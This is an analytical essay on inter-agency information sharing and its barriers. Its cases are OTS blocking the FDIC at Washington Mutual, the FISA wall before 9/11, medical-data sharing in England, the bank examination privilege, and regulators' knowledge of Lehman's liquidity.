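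WaMu had moved to new headquarters in 2006, and for four months OTS also did not give the FDIC's examiner a workspace there or access to the electronic library of documents that WaMu had prepared for its regulators. The FDIC got both in late October, again after an appeal to Washington.

In 2007 OTS let the FDIC join the examination but would not let it review the home loan files. The FDIC wanted to know whether WaMu was following the bank regulators' October 2006 guidance on mortgages whose payments could later rise steeply. Lenders were supposed to check that borrowers could afford the full payments, and WaMu calculated that complying would cut its lending by a third. OTS objected that a second review would duplicate its own work and burden the bank. The FDIC offered to divide the files. OTS then said it was not yet checking any files against the guidance, because it was giving WaMu time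 to change its practices. An FDIC official asked to join that review when it took place, and reported that Finn had answered "No".

In 2008 OTS objected that nine examiners, the number the FDIC wanted to send, were too many. It again kept them from the loan files, and said they could assess the quality of WaMu's loans by reading OTS's own working papers. On 27 February, after WaMu had reported heavy losses, OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3. As the FDIC described the agreement, that rating was enough to establish heightened risk. Rymer gave a stricter definition, under which the bank also had to be short of capital, and WaMu officially was not. There is no sign that OTS opened the loan files to the FDIC after the downgrade.

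### Two ratings for one bank

The FDIC used its own scale, from A (low) to E (serious), to rate the danger a large bank posed to the insurance fund. Its examiner at WaMu assigned a grade every quarter. The comparison below comes from the inspectors general.

| Period | FDIC's internal grade | Official rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 |
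| June to December 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

Part of this gap arose because the FDIC's grade took future losses into account, while examiners in practice used the official rating to describe a bank's current condition. But WaMu's risk category for deposit insurance depended only on the official rating and the bank's capital, not on the FDIC's grade. From 2007 the rate within the best category also depended on the bank's ratings from private credit agencies, and the FDIC could adjust the rate slightly. In the second quarter of 2008 the FDIC charged WaMu about $52 million. An official rating of 4 would have raised the rate from 10 to 28 cents a year per $100 of deposits, and the charge to roughly $145 million.

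The agencies spent the summer of 2008 arguing over that rating. In May the FDIC gave OTS an analysis showing that WaMu would need another $5 billion of capital to survive a severe downturn. OTS rejected the analysis because it did not follow standard accounting principles. OTS confirmed the 3 at a meeting with WaMu's board on 15 July. The FDIC later told the Senate that its examiners had told the board at that meeting that they considered WaMu a 4, but the subcommittee's timeline lists the FDIC as agreeing with the 3. In August the FDIC argued in writing for a 4, and on 8 September it took the matter to OTS's chief operating officer, who replied that the regional offices should finish their discussions first. OTS accepted the 4 on 18 September. Depositors were already withdrawing their money, and OTS closed the bank seven days later.

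The FDIC sold WaMu to JPMorgan the same day for $1.9 billion, and the insurance fund lost nothing. Without a buyer, the FDIC would have had to liquidate the bank, which it estimated would cost between $25.3 billion and $57.8 billion, with a midpoint of $41.5 billion. The fund held about $45 billion.

### Why OTS kept the FDIC out

OTS's stated concern about duplicate examinations had some merit. Senator Tom Coburn told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that OTS's examinations of WaMu took up the equivalent of 15 full-time staff a year. A second team asking the same questions would have taken more of the bank's time, and the 2002 agreement required the FDIC to rely on the main supervisor's work as far as possible. But the concern about duplication cannot explain why the FDIC's examiner went without a desk or documents that WaMu had already prepared, or why the FDIC could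 not join a review that OTS had yet to begin.

WaMu's fees are a less flattering explanation. OTS was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, not by taxpayers. WaMu provided 12% to 15% of OTS's revenue from 2003 to 2008, or more than $30 million a year according to the Treasury's inspector general. OTS therefore had reason to keep WaMu content, particularly since an American bank could change its regulator by changing its charter. In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent" by assets.

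However, WaMu was already paying a similar share in 2003 and 2004, when OTS welcomed FDIC examiners. Finn's instruction also covered every savings bank rated 1 or 2, not just WaMu. The fees may explain OTS's leniency towards WaMu better than its treatment of the FDIC. But the two could be connected, because a lenient supervisor has more to fear from a second opinion, especially once the bank starts making riskier loans.

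The agencies also had different missions. William Isaac, a former chairman of the FDIC, observed that OTS wanted to rehabilitate WaMu and keep it in business, while the FDIC, as insurer, wanted to resolve the bank's problems quickly, before it lost more value. This helps explain the dispute over the rating in 2008. It also gave OTS some reason to worry about what the FDIC would do once it was inside the bank. At a meeting that August, FDIC officials suggested in front of WaMu's managers that the bank find a "strategic partner", which Reich reportedly thought wholly inappropriate. But the difference in missions explains less about 2006, when the two agencies agreed on the rating and OTS refused anyway.

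Protecting turf is the motive that best fits the timing of OTS's resistance. OTS cooperated while the FDIC supervised another bank in the same group, but resisted once the FDIC became an outsider checking OTS's work. Models of turf competition predict this change, since a holder that expects nothing in return has less reason to share. The inspectors general found that OTS took the FDIC's requests as an insult to its examiners' abilities. In July 2008 a senior OTS official complained that the FDIC had "confused its role as insurer" with that of the main regulator. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, accused OTS of fighting a turf war while its largest bank was losing value.

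OTS may have kept out the SEC as well as the FDIC. In June 2008 the SEC wrote to OTS that WaMu's lawyer had said OTS told the bank not to give the SEC documents about OTS's review of the bank's property appraisals. OTS may have been protecting its turf here too, or it may have been relying on the examination privilege, which legally protects a supervisor's exchanges with a bank.

The emails are unusually direct evidence of motive, but the subcommittee chose them from more than 50 million pages and grouped them under a heading about OTS impeding the FDIC. The FDIC's staff could be scornful too. Before one request in January 2007, an FDIC regional official who expected another refusal wrote, "let them make fools of themselves again".

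### Whether access would have made a difference

The FDIC had staff at WaMu throughout but did not challenge the bank's official rating until mid-2008. It agreed with the rating of 2 because borrowers were still repaying their loans and the bank was profitable, even though the FDIC's own quarterly report had warned in 2005 that WaMu's loans might do badly in a downturn. When the FDIC reviewed WaMu's premium for the third quarter of 2007, it decided against a small increase, partly because one was about to take effect automatically. The inspectors general concluded that what the FDIC learned from joining the examinations did not lead it to dispute the rating any earlier.

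OTS could see every loan file it wanted. It criticised WaMu's lending standards year after year but still rated the bank fundamentally sound until 2008. More information would not necessarily have made the FDIC act differently.

The refusals still did some harm. The FDIC suspected that OTS's examiners had not studied the loan files closely enough to understand the risk. Without the files, the FDIC could not easily support a disagreement, and OTS had already used the lack of disagreement as a reason to keep the FDIC out. In August 2008 the FDIC obtained a forecast of WaMu's balance sheet that it had been requesting for months. An FDIC official wrote that the FDIC's scepticism was forcing OTS to look harder at the numbers.

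The FDIC could also recommend enforcement action to OTS, wait 60 days, and then ask its own board for permission to act alone, but it did not use this power. The director of OTS sat on that board. FDIC officials told the inspectors general that persuasion was easier. One told the subcommittee that the FDIC had never used the power against any bank, because the other regulators would have seen it as "an act of war".

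Reading the files in 2007 probably would not have saved WaMu. Reich blamed the failure on a run by depositors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw nearly $17 billion in eight days after Lehman's bankruptcy, but WaMu had also lost more than $5 billion in the three quarters to June 2008, largely because of its mortgages. It had made many of those loans before the FDIC asked to see the files. An earlier review might have stopped some of the later loans and given the regulators more time to find new capital or a buyer.

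### A new agreement and the end of OTS

In April 2010 the FDIC told the Senate that it wanted to decide for itself when and how to examine a bank, and to keep staff permanently at the largest ones. The inspectors general recommended wider access at every bank with at least $10 billion in assets. They pointed to IndyMac, a savings bank that had failed in July 2008. The FDIC had not classed it as a bank whose failure could threaten the financial system, but its failure consumed 24% of the insurance fund. In July 2010 the FDIC's board approved a revised agreement with the other regulators. The FDIC also proposed to give the official rating less weight in setting large banks' premiums, and calculated that WaMu would have paid significantly more under the new formula.

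Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, also in July 2010. A year later, most of the savings banks it had supervised passed to another part of the Treasury, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. That ended the quarrel between OTS and the FDIC, but FDIC witnesses said in the subcommittee's staff report, part of which *PART 8* (2011) reproduces, that the remaining regulators sometimes resisted too. The revised agreement may matter more than the abolition of OTS, since a new supervisor could have used the old test in the same way.

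## Fear of blame and legal penalties

The OTS officials who kept the FDIC away from Washington Mutual's loan files were defending their agency, but officials also withhold information to protect themselves. If a disclosure goes wrong, investigators can usually trace it to the person who approved it, who may then lose a security clearance or a job, or go to prison. Usually nobody finds out when an official withholds a record that would have helped another agency.

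### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose an official who considers only their own interests must decide whether to share a record. If they share it, they have a 1% chance of receiving credit worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 1,000 for wrongful disclosure. If they withhold it, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that the record would have prevented. If the disaster happens, there is only a 5% chance that anyone blames them, which would also bring a penalty of 1,000.

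| Choice | Calculation | Expected value to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 1% × 10 − 0.1% × 1,000 | −0.9 |
| Withhold | −(1% × 5% × 1,000) | −0.5 |
| Share, if the penalty for wrongful disclosure is 100 | 1% × 10 − 0.1% × 100 | 0 |
| Withhold, if the chance of blame after a disaster is 50% | −(1% × 50% × 1,000) | −5 |

With the original numbers, the official withholds the information even though the disaster is ten times as likely as a wrongful disclosure. If the penalty is cut to 100, the official shares, because sharing is then worth 0 and withholding is still worth −0.5. The official also shares if the chance of blame rises to 50%, because withholding is then worth −5 and sharing is worth −0.9. Increasing the credit for sharing would have the same effect only if it rose above 50, five times its original value.

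The official acts on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. If a clearer law persuaded them that the chance of a penalty was 0.05% rather than 0.1%, sharing would be worth −0.4 and they would share. Clarifying the law could therefore increase sharing even if the penalty stayed the same.

### Careers and criminal law

The official in this example weighs the likely gains and losses and has no special dislike of risk. Sales likewise attributes intelligence officials' caution to penalties that really are larger than the rewards. Government pay depends more on seniority than on performance, and managers have little money for bonuses. But managers can demote officials, move them to worse jobs or make their positions so uncomfortable that they leave.

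Officials are less likely to be punished for a mistake they share with colleagues. Sales knew of no CIA analyst whom the agency had disciplined for joining the mistaken consensus that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An official who approves the release of a file lacks that protection, and can expect the blame if the recipient leaks it to a newspaper or if a foreign spy steals it from the recipient. If the recipient makes good use of the file, the official may get some thanks, but their own agency may resent them for helping a rival.

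Some disclosures are also crimes. Under the Trade Secrets Act, American officials who release a company's confidential information without legal authority face up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of their job, and it is often unclear who has that authority. Sales imagines a Homeland Security official who holds details of a chemical plant's weaknesses. The local police would need them in an attack, but the official may hesitate to share them. The chance of prosecution may be tiny, but in the worked example a chance of one in a thousand was enough to discourage sharing.

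If an agency fails to prevent an attack, Congress may also reorganise it and give some of its work to rivals. Sales thinks this does little to encourage sharing, because the harm is spread across the whole staff while the penalty for a wrongful disclosure falls on whoever approved it. In a crisis, the risk of withholding can outweigh the risk of sharing. If the chance of disaster in the example rose from 1% to 2%, the official's expected loss from withholding would be 1.0, and they would share. Sales suggests that something like this made intelligence officials unusually willing to share in the summer of 2001, when they expected an attack, though perhaps still not willing enough.

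### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations

For years before September 2001, fear of breaking the law discouraged American intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets a special court approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists under looser standards than those for ordinary criminal cases. To stop criminal investigators from using FISA to avoid the stricter standards, Congress required the government to certify that "the purpose" of a wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. Judges later took this to mean the primary purpose.

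The Justice Department worried that if prosecutors and intelligence officers worked closely together, the surveillance court might conclude that the real purpose of a wiretap was prosecution and refuse it. In 1995 the department therefore issued two sets of procedures to separate them, a separation soon called "the wall". The first set covered the investigations that followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and officials acknowledged in it that they were going beyond what the law required. The second, which Attorney General Janet Reno issued that July, covered all the department's intelligence investigations.

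The July procedures allowed sharing but restricted it. If surveillance produced facts that reasonably indicated a significant federal crime, the FBI had to tell the department's Criminal Division. Prosecutors could then advise the FBI on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct the surveillance. Information had to pass, one item at a time, through the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which also prepared applications to the surveillance court. Only the intelligence side could start an exchange. According to Sales, contact between the two sides fell after 1995, and what remained came too late to be of much use.

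FBI staff then applied the procedures more broadly than their terms required. The procedures concerned what intelligence agents could tell prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission found in chapter 3 of its report that they did not restrict exchanges between FBI agents working on intelligence and those working on crimes, but that barriers developed between these agents too, even within a single squad. The bureau's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Many agents came to believe that they could not give criminal investigators anything obtained under FISA. Some extended the supposed ban to intelligence unrelated to FISA, including reports from the CIA and the NSA.

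The surveillance court gave staff further reason to be careful. In September 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications for surveillance connected with major terrorist attacks. Some applications misstated how well the FBI was keeping its intelligence and criminal investigations apart. The court barred one FBI agent from submitting sworn statements and required staff who received certain FISA material to certify that they understood the limits on passing it to prosecutors. Although the court was punishing inaccurate statements rather than sharing itself, an agent could easily conclude that contact with criminal investigators might end a career.

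### The search for Mihdhar

The consequences appeared in the summer of 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on that summer, describes how an FBI analyst it calls "Jane" went to New York on 11 June to meet the agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole. She showed them photographs of suspects at an al Qaeda meeting in Kuala Lumpur and knew that one of the men was Khaled al Mihdhar. She had also found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from earlier work. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, so she did not mention their contents. The restriction was real, but she could have asked for permission.

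A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not say so. He later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

On 22 August Jane and a colleague learned from the immigration service that Mihdhar had entered the country. On 28 August she sent the FBI's New York office a request to find him and marked it routine, which gave the office 30 days to respond. One of the Cole agents saw it and asked for more information. She told him that he could not join the search because he was a criminal investigator. She also said he had to destroy his copy of the request because it drew on the restricted NSA reports. He asked her to consult the bureau's National Security Law Unit, and she reported back that only intelligence agents could take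 part. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die", and she answered that she was not making up the rules.

The Commission later compared what she had told the agent with the rules:

| Question | What Jane told the agent | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Could a criminal investigator look for Mihdhar? | No, only an intelligence agent could | Yes, because he was wanted in connection with the Cole bombing |
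| What kind of case did the search need? | A new intelligence case | The existing Cole criminal case was enough |
| Could the agent use the NSA's information? | No, and he had to destroy his copy | Yes, because the NSA had approved passing it to him |

The New York office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help. The Commission thought a larger and different search might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, but that the investigators would also have needed luck. If the FBI had found them, it could have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case.

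The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules, and nothing in the exchange shows that Jane was afraid for her job. But fear may explain why the confusion led to less sharing rather than more. People who misunderstand a complicated rule about sharing might be expected to share too much in some cases and too little in others, unless one mistake is much more dangerous for them. By 2001 the court had punished an FBI agent for mistakes in surveillance applications, while a failure to share carried no comparable penalty. The warnings on the NSA's reports also discouraged sharing, so we cannot separate the effect of fear from that of written instructions in this case.

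Other agencies also did less that summer because they read their instructions cautiously. On 5 July, officials from the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and several other agencies attended a briefing on the terrorist threat. They remembered being told not to circulate what they heard, and took this to mean that they could brief their superiors but not warn their field offices. A National Security Council official remembered telling them to take the information back to their agencies and do what they could with it within its classification limits. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could send to field offices but never received one.

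### Changing the law after September 2001

After Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance, and intelligence officers could consult criminal investigators without putting a wiretap at risk. The Act also let prosecutors give intelligence agencies information from grand juries and criminal wiretaps.

In March 2002 the Justice Department adopted new procedures that let the two sides work together closely. In May the surveillance court approved only part of them and still barred prosecutors from directing or controlling surveillance. The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which Congress had created in 1978 but which had never heard a case. On 18 November 2002 its three judges ruled for the government. They held that the original Act had not required the wall,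 at least in prosecutions for crimes such as espionage and terrorism, and that the new test was constitutional. The government still could not use FISA solely to gather evidence of past crimes for a prosecution.

If the judges were right, the Justice Department had imposed a separation that Congress never required, and FBI staff then enforced a stricter version of it. The department's caution was easier to defend in 1995, when several courts had adopted the primary-purpose test and no higher court had rejected it for FISA cases.

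The PATRIOT Act removed some legal doubts about sharing information, but *Mending Walls* (Sales, 2010) lists other laws that could still discourage it. One is the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies disclose personal records. Another is the National Security Act, which bars the CIA from internal security work and might make its staff wary of helping the FBI.

### Privacy law at an American university

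Health-privacy law can also lead officials to share less than they are allowed to. On 16 April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech, a public university, shot 32 people dead. Several university offices knew of earlier signs that he was disturbed, but none knew of them all. That August, a review panel appointed by Virginia's governor reported that officials in the counselling centre, the campus police, the dean of students' office and elsewhere said they had not told one another because they had believed that federal laws on health and education records forbade it. The panel found that those laws left ample room to share information about a potentially dangerous person.

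These offices belonged to one public institution, although the campus police were also a law enforcement agency with their own duties. The officials gave this explanation after the shootings, when a legal ban was a less embarrassing reason than inattention. Some may not have thought much about privacy law before the shootings.

Some legal barriers are real. In early 2020 American public health agencies wanted data from companies that process records for hospitals, but the companies could release it only if their contracts with the hospitals expressly allowed it. In April the federal health department created a safe harbour by announcing that it would not penalise companies that shared such data in good faith during the emergency. The British government went further and ordered data holders to share.

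### England's patient-information notices

In England, data protection law applies to organisations, but the duty to keep a patient's confidences falls on the individual professional. Mitchell, Brigden and colleagues (2021) explained in *Regulation and use of confidential patient information for genomic and medical research* that a family doctor who releases a record may therefore be personally liable if the patient's consent turns out to be invalid. Regulations from 2002 let professionals disclose some information about infectious diseases and cancer without fear of a lawsuit. The official adviser on patient confidentiality later added a guiding principle that staff have a duty to share information for patients' direct care, but Mitchell and colleagues thought this had changed little in practice.

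From March 2020 the Health Secretary used the same regulations to issue four notices. They required GP practices, local authorities, NHS Digital (then the health service's central data body) and other organisations to use and share confidential patient information for purposes connected with COVID-19. The regulations set aside the duty of confidentiality for anything necessary to comply, so these organisations had legal protection when they followed the notices. Data protection law still applied, and they also had to use as little information as possible and remove patients' identities where they could.

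The government commissioned Mitchell and colleagues to evaluate how the notices affected research. They reviewed research projects, interviewed 13 experts and officials, and ran a focus group with ten members of the public. They concluded that the notices had been essential for sharing data in the pandemic and had made access much faster. Several interviewees saw compulsion as a major benefit, because data holders had often hesitated even when patients had given consent. But Mitchell and colleagues could not separate the effect of the legal change from the effects of simpler procedures and the signal that ministers wanted data shared.

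UK Biobank provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test. It is a research charity that follows the health of 500,000 volunteers, all of whom agreed in writing to let it see their medical records. In England it needed GP practices to release many of those records, and it tried several ways of getting them. The figures below come from UK Biobank (2020) and from UK Biobank's *Obstacles to obtaining coded primary care data*. TPP, INPS and EMIS supply practices with software for patient records.

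| Request | If the practice did nothing | Practices that released data |
|---|---|---|
| Practices using TPP software, by 2017 | Data released | All but one |
| About 600 practices using INPS software, from late 2016 | Data released | All |
| About 4,000 practices using EMIS software, from October 2018 | Data withheld | About 4% after several months |
| 600 practices, July 2019 | Data withheld | 15% after three months |
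| 97 practices, January 2020 | Data withheld | 7% after about a month |
| Practices under the pandemic notice | Release was compulsory | 100% |
| 100 practices, after the notice expired in June 2022 | Data withheld | About 10% |

The notice clearly worked, and the rate fell again once it expired. But it probably did not work mainly by removing legal doubt. By the time of the 2018 request, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had confirmed in writing that the volunteers' consent was valid, yet most practices still did not agree to the request. In the earlier requests, where a practice had to object to stop the release, hardly any did, even though doctors owed their patients the same duty of confidentiality.

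The effort involved also seems to have mattered. Practices complained that they lacked the time and skills to assess the data protection risks. Some had local policies that accepted only consent forms signed in the previous six months, although the ICO had confirmed that the volunteers' older forms met the legal standard. A co-chair of the doctors' joint IT committee had also advised practices in November 2018 not to agree. UK Biobank concluded that its request looked risky and onerous to a busy practice. Under the notice, practices no longer had to make the decision.

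UK Biobank wanted the data, so its account of why practices refused is not neutral. It is also a charity, and agencies may behave differently when they share with one another. medConfidential (2023), a medical privacy campaign group, suggested that the notice may have been acceptable because it covered only COVID-19. On that view, a general order to share might have met more resistance.

The evidence on public bodies themselves is more mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2020), which studies the social effects of data and AI, noted reports that local governments could not get timely data on local coronavirus outbreaks or on patients who were shielding (staying at home because the virus was especially dangerous to them). The Institute for Government's *Legislation to support data sharing* blames cultural and organisational barriers more than the law, because some officials did not know what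 powers they had and others were afraid to use them. *Data sharing during coronavirus*, which draws on six case studies, also concludes that existing legislation was not a barrier, and gives more weight to changes in working practice forced by the pandemic.

Shortly before the notices ended, NHS England (2022) told organisations that they would no longer have to share data but could continue if they had another legal basis. Most of the GP practices that UK Biobank approached afterwards still did not agree to share.

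In February 2026 the government gave NHS England responsibility for sharing some GP data with researchers. Under new directions, NHS England can pass on information it already collects from GP records to approved studies, including those whose participants have given explicit consent. UK Biobank (2026) welcomed the change because NHS England, rather than GPs, would be legally liable for these data. Practices remain responsible for the records they hold. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, points out in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the partners in a practice are still ultimately legally accountable for those records.

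### The abuses that fear prevents

Fear of punishment also deters officials from misconduct. Sales accepts that cautious officials are less likely to repeat abuses such as the FBI's wiretapping of Martin Luther King or the CIA's surveillance of American antiwar activists. The wall had a legitimate purpose too, because without some limit, a prosecutor who could not meet the stricter standard for a criminal wiretap could have asked an intelligence officer to get one under FISA instead.

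Abuse of medical records is common enough to worry the British regulator, the ICO. Its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) reported in November that health organisations had already notified the regulator of more than 300 cases of unauthorised access that year. Some staff had looked up people they knew. In March 2026 The Guardian reported that confidential health records from UK Biobank had been exposed online. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords question about whether ministers knew of this before they signed the February directions. The government had not given a substantive answer by the end of April. GPs who had hesitated to send their patients' records to UK Biobank may feel that the Guardian report justified their hesitation.

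Sales argues in *Mending Walls* that more sharing can protect privacy, because agencies that pool information do not each need to put the same person under surveillance. This is plausible where the recipient would otherwise collect the information itself, as the FBI planned to do with bin Laden's telephone calls. It is less plausible for medical records, which a police force or an immigration service would often have no other way to obtain.

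A government can punish snooping severely and still protect officials who share in good faith. But weaker penalties for honest mistakes also make officials less careful. In the worked example, with a penalty of 1,000, the official shares a record only if the chance that the disclosure is wrongful is below 0.06%. With a penalty of 100, the limit rises to 0.6%, so the official will share records up to ten times as risky. Keeping the penalty at 1,000 and raising the chance of blame for withholding to 50% has nearly the same effect, with a limit of 0.51%. The added risk may be acceptable for a hospital's count of empty beds but not for the name of an informant.

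## Confidentiality owed to the regulated firm

Bank supervisors owe the banks they examine a duty of confidentiality, similar to the one that the English doctors who hesitated to release records owed their patients. A bank's managers will admit more about which loans are going bad if they expect the examiner to keep it private. If the news got out, depositors might withdraw their money, rivals might approach the bank's best customers, and shareholders or prosecutors might use the admission in court. Supervisors therefore promise secrecy, which becomes a problem when another agency needs to know what they have found.

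### The examination privilege

In American lawsuits, supervisors can keep some of this material secret under the examination privilege. Its purpose, according to the law firm K&L Gates, is to "preserve candor" between banks and their examiners. The privilege covers the examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them, but not plain facts, such as how much a borrower owes. *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (Presnell, 2022) explains that if a report mixes the two, the supervisor must black out the opinions and hand over the facts. Documents that a bank wrote for some other purpose usually fall outside the privilege, even if the bank later gave them to an examiner.

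The privilege belongs to the supervisor, so a bank cannot claim it on the supervisor's behalf. A court can override it if the person seeking the documents shows good cause. Judges weigh how relevant the material is, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. The last factor concerns officials' candour, although the privilege is usually defended as a way to protect banks' candour.

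A supervisor can also lose the privilege by showing the material to outsiders, and courts have disagreed about who counts as an outsider. *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016) describes a case in which shareholders suing a bank wanted its correspondence with two supervisors. The trial court thought the supervisors had given up the privilege by sending their examination reports to the bank. On that view, a supervisor could keep the privilege only by withholding the report from the bank it had examined. In 1992 an appeals court disagreed, describing supervision as an "iterative process of comment by the regulators and response by the bank".

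A member of the public who files a freedom of information request has less chance than a litigant of obtaining examination records because, as Business Law Today's *Ten Key Points about the Bank Examination Privilege* (2017) points out, the exemption for bank examinations has no good-cause exception. State law varies. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* contrasts Delaware, which strictly shields examination records, with Michigan, whose supreme court held in 1934 that a secrecy law did not stop state officials from testifying. LexisNexis' *Bank Examination Privilege Compliance Checklist* (June 2025) reported that a recent federal ruling pointed to closer scrutiny of the privilege. A bank therefore cannot be certain that a supervisor's findings will stay out of court.

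### Laws that let agencies share

The privilege does not forbid one agency from giving a finding to another, but a supervisor that did so might once have worried that a court would treat the other agency as an outsider and the privilege as waived. Congress dealt with this in 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), which lets a bank supervisor keep its privilege when it shares information with another federal agency. In 2008 the provision protected what the Federal Reserve gave to the SEC, but not what the SEC gave to the Federal Reserve. Congress gave the SEC a similar protection in 2010.

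Banks also have their own secrets, such as advice from their lawyers. A client who shows such advice to an outsider normally loses the privilege that keeps it out of court. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives it to a bank supervisor keeps that privilege against everyone else. This protection matters to banks because supervisors claim the power to demand such material, though NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes that they have it.

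Banks take the exact wording of these laws seriously. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, section 1828(x) did not mention it. The bureau assured firms that they would keep their privilege, and then adopted a rule to that effect. According to Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*, firms and their lawyers were still worried, and in December 2012 Congress added the bureau to the law. The episode is good evidence that firms fear disclosure, but it does not show how much they would have withheld.

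Officials can also face criminal penalties for disclosing a firm's information. The Trade Secrets Act punishes those who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. A separate law, *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist), makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, to outsiders without permission.

Congress has given financial regulators much of the authority they need to exchange information with one another. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes federal law, permits the main bank supervisors, the SEC and several other agencies to exchange examination reports. The Justice Department read an earlier version, which covered only the bank supervisors, as permitting exchanges "without apparent qualification".

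A supervisor can therefore usually share a finding with another federal regulator legally and keep its privilege. But these laws do little to limit what the recipient does with the finding. A bank may not care whether the Federal Reserve keeps its privilege if the SEC can read the finding and open an investigation.

### What a supervisor loses by passing a finding on

Firms could become less candid with their supervisor if it shares what they say with other agencies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank discovers a mistake in how it values its loans. Telling its supervisor early is worth 2 to the bank, because the supervisor will help it correct the mistake quietly. If the admission reaches an enforcement agency, the bank loses 100. The bank will therefore tell its supervisor only if it thinks the chance of the admission reaching an enforcement agency is below 2%.

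Suppose the supervisor oversees 40 banks like this one, and each makes one such mistake a year. Correcting a mistake early is worth 1 to the public, and an enforcement case is worth another 10. The supervisor has always kept its findings to itself, but now begins to pass on one in 20. In the first year, the banks haven't noticed the change and still admit everything. After that, they see that the chance of enforcement is 5% and stop reporting their mistakes, so the supervisor learns only of those its examiners find on their own.

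| Supervisor's policy | Mistakes found | Value of early correction | Value of enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on nothing | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Passes on one in 20, first year | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Later years, if examiners find half of all mistakes unaided | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Later years, if examiners find 80% unaided | 32 | 32 | 16 | 48 |

With these numbers, passing findings on is worthwhile in the long run only if the examiners can find more than two thirds of the mistakes without help. The supervisor may also refuse to share even when sharing would be better for the public, because the enforcement agency gets the credit for each case while the supervisor loses the bank's candour. The argument for withholding is much weaker when the recipient is another supervisor that will keep the findings secret, since the bank then has little more to fear than before.

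The size of this effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the admissions that banks decide not to make. Supervisors can also inspect banks, so they depend less on candour, although an examiner still has to know what to look for. SEC staff described Lehman as "highly cooperative" and said it gave them everything they asked for. But even though supervision was confidential, Lehman did not volunteer that it was using Repo 105, a device that made its debts look smaller.

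### What the SEC and the New York Fed knew about Lehman

The SEC supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme that it had created in 2004 for large investment banks, which would otherwise have come under European supervision. The SEC was mainly concerned with liquidity. In March 2008 Bear Stearns, a similar investment bank, nearly collapsed, and senior officials thought Lehman might be next. The New York Fed, as a potential lender to Lehman, then placed its own staff there.

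Lehman sent both agencies the same daily summaries of its liquidity. Each agency therefore had the raw figures but not the other's conclusions about them. The table draws on Valukas (2010), *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, and on his testimony to Congress.

| Information | SEC | New York Fed | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion deposit at Citibank, counted in the liquidity pool | Knew in June | Knew by 20 August | The SEC did not tell the New York Fed |
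| $5 billion pledged to JPMorgan, counted in the pool | Learned on 12 September that it was in the pool | Knew of the pledge in July, and by 20 August that it was in the pool | Not until 12 September |
| SEC reviews of liquidity and commercial property across the investment banks | Had drafts | Asked for them | The SEC declined |
| Tests of whether Lehman could survive a run | Took part | Designed them | Yes |

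The emails in Valukas's report cast doubt on his statement to Congress that neither the SEC nor the New York Fed knew the full amount on 20 August. That day a New York Fed official listed both the $5 billion at JPMorgan and the $2 billion at Citibank, and a colleague replied that Lehman seemed to have $7 billion less available than it reported. The colleague could see an argument for counting the money if the banks returned it every night, but did not think it right to call it unencumbered. By then, only the SEC's information was incomplete.

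The SEC nearly discovered the rest by itself. In late August its staff learned that JPMorgan wanted Lehman to pledge $5 billion, and asked Lehman about it. Lehman's treasurer told them that this would "not affect" the liquidity pool. A call to the New York Fed might have corrected this. On 12 September, three days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, an SEC analyst wrote to a contact at the New York Fed that the pool was "almost totally locked up", with $15 billion at JPMorgan and $10 billion at other banks.

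Neither agency made Lehman correct the liquidity figure it gave the public, although investors were still relying on it. Each agency subtracted the doubtful assets in its own calculations. A former senior official in the SEC programme told Valukas that the SEC was comfortable with letting firms settle their public numbers with their accountants. A New York Fed official said that how Lehman reported its liquidity was "up to the SEC and the world".

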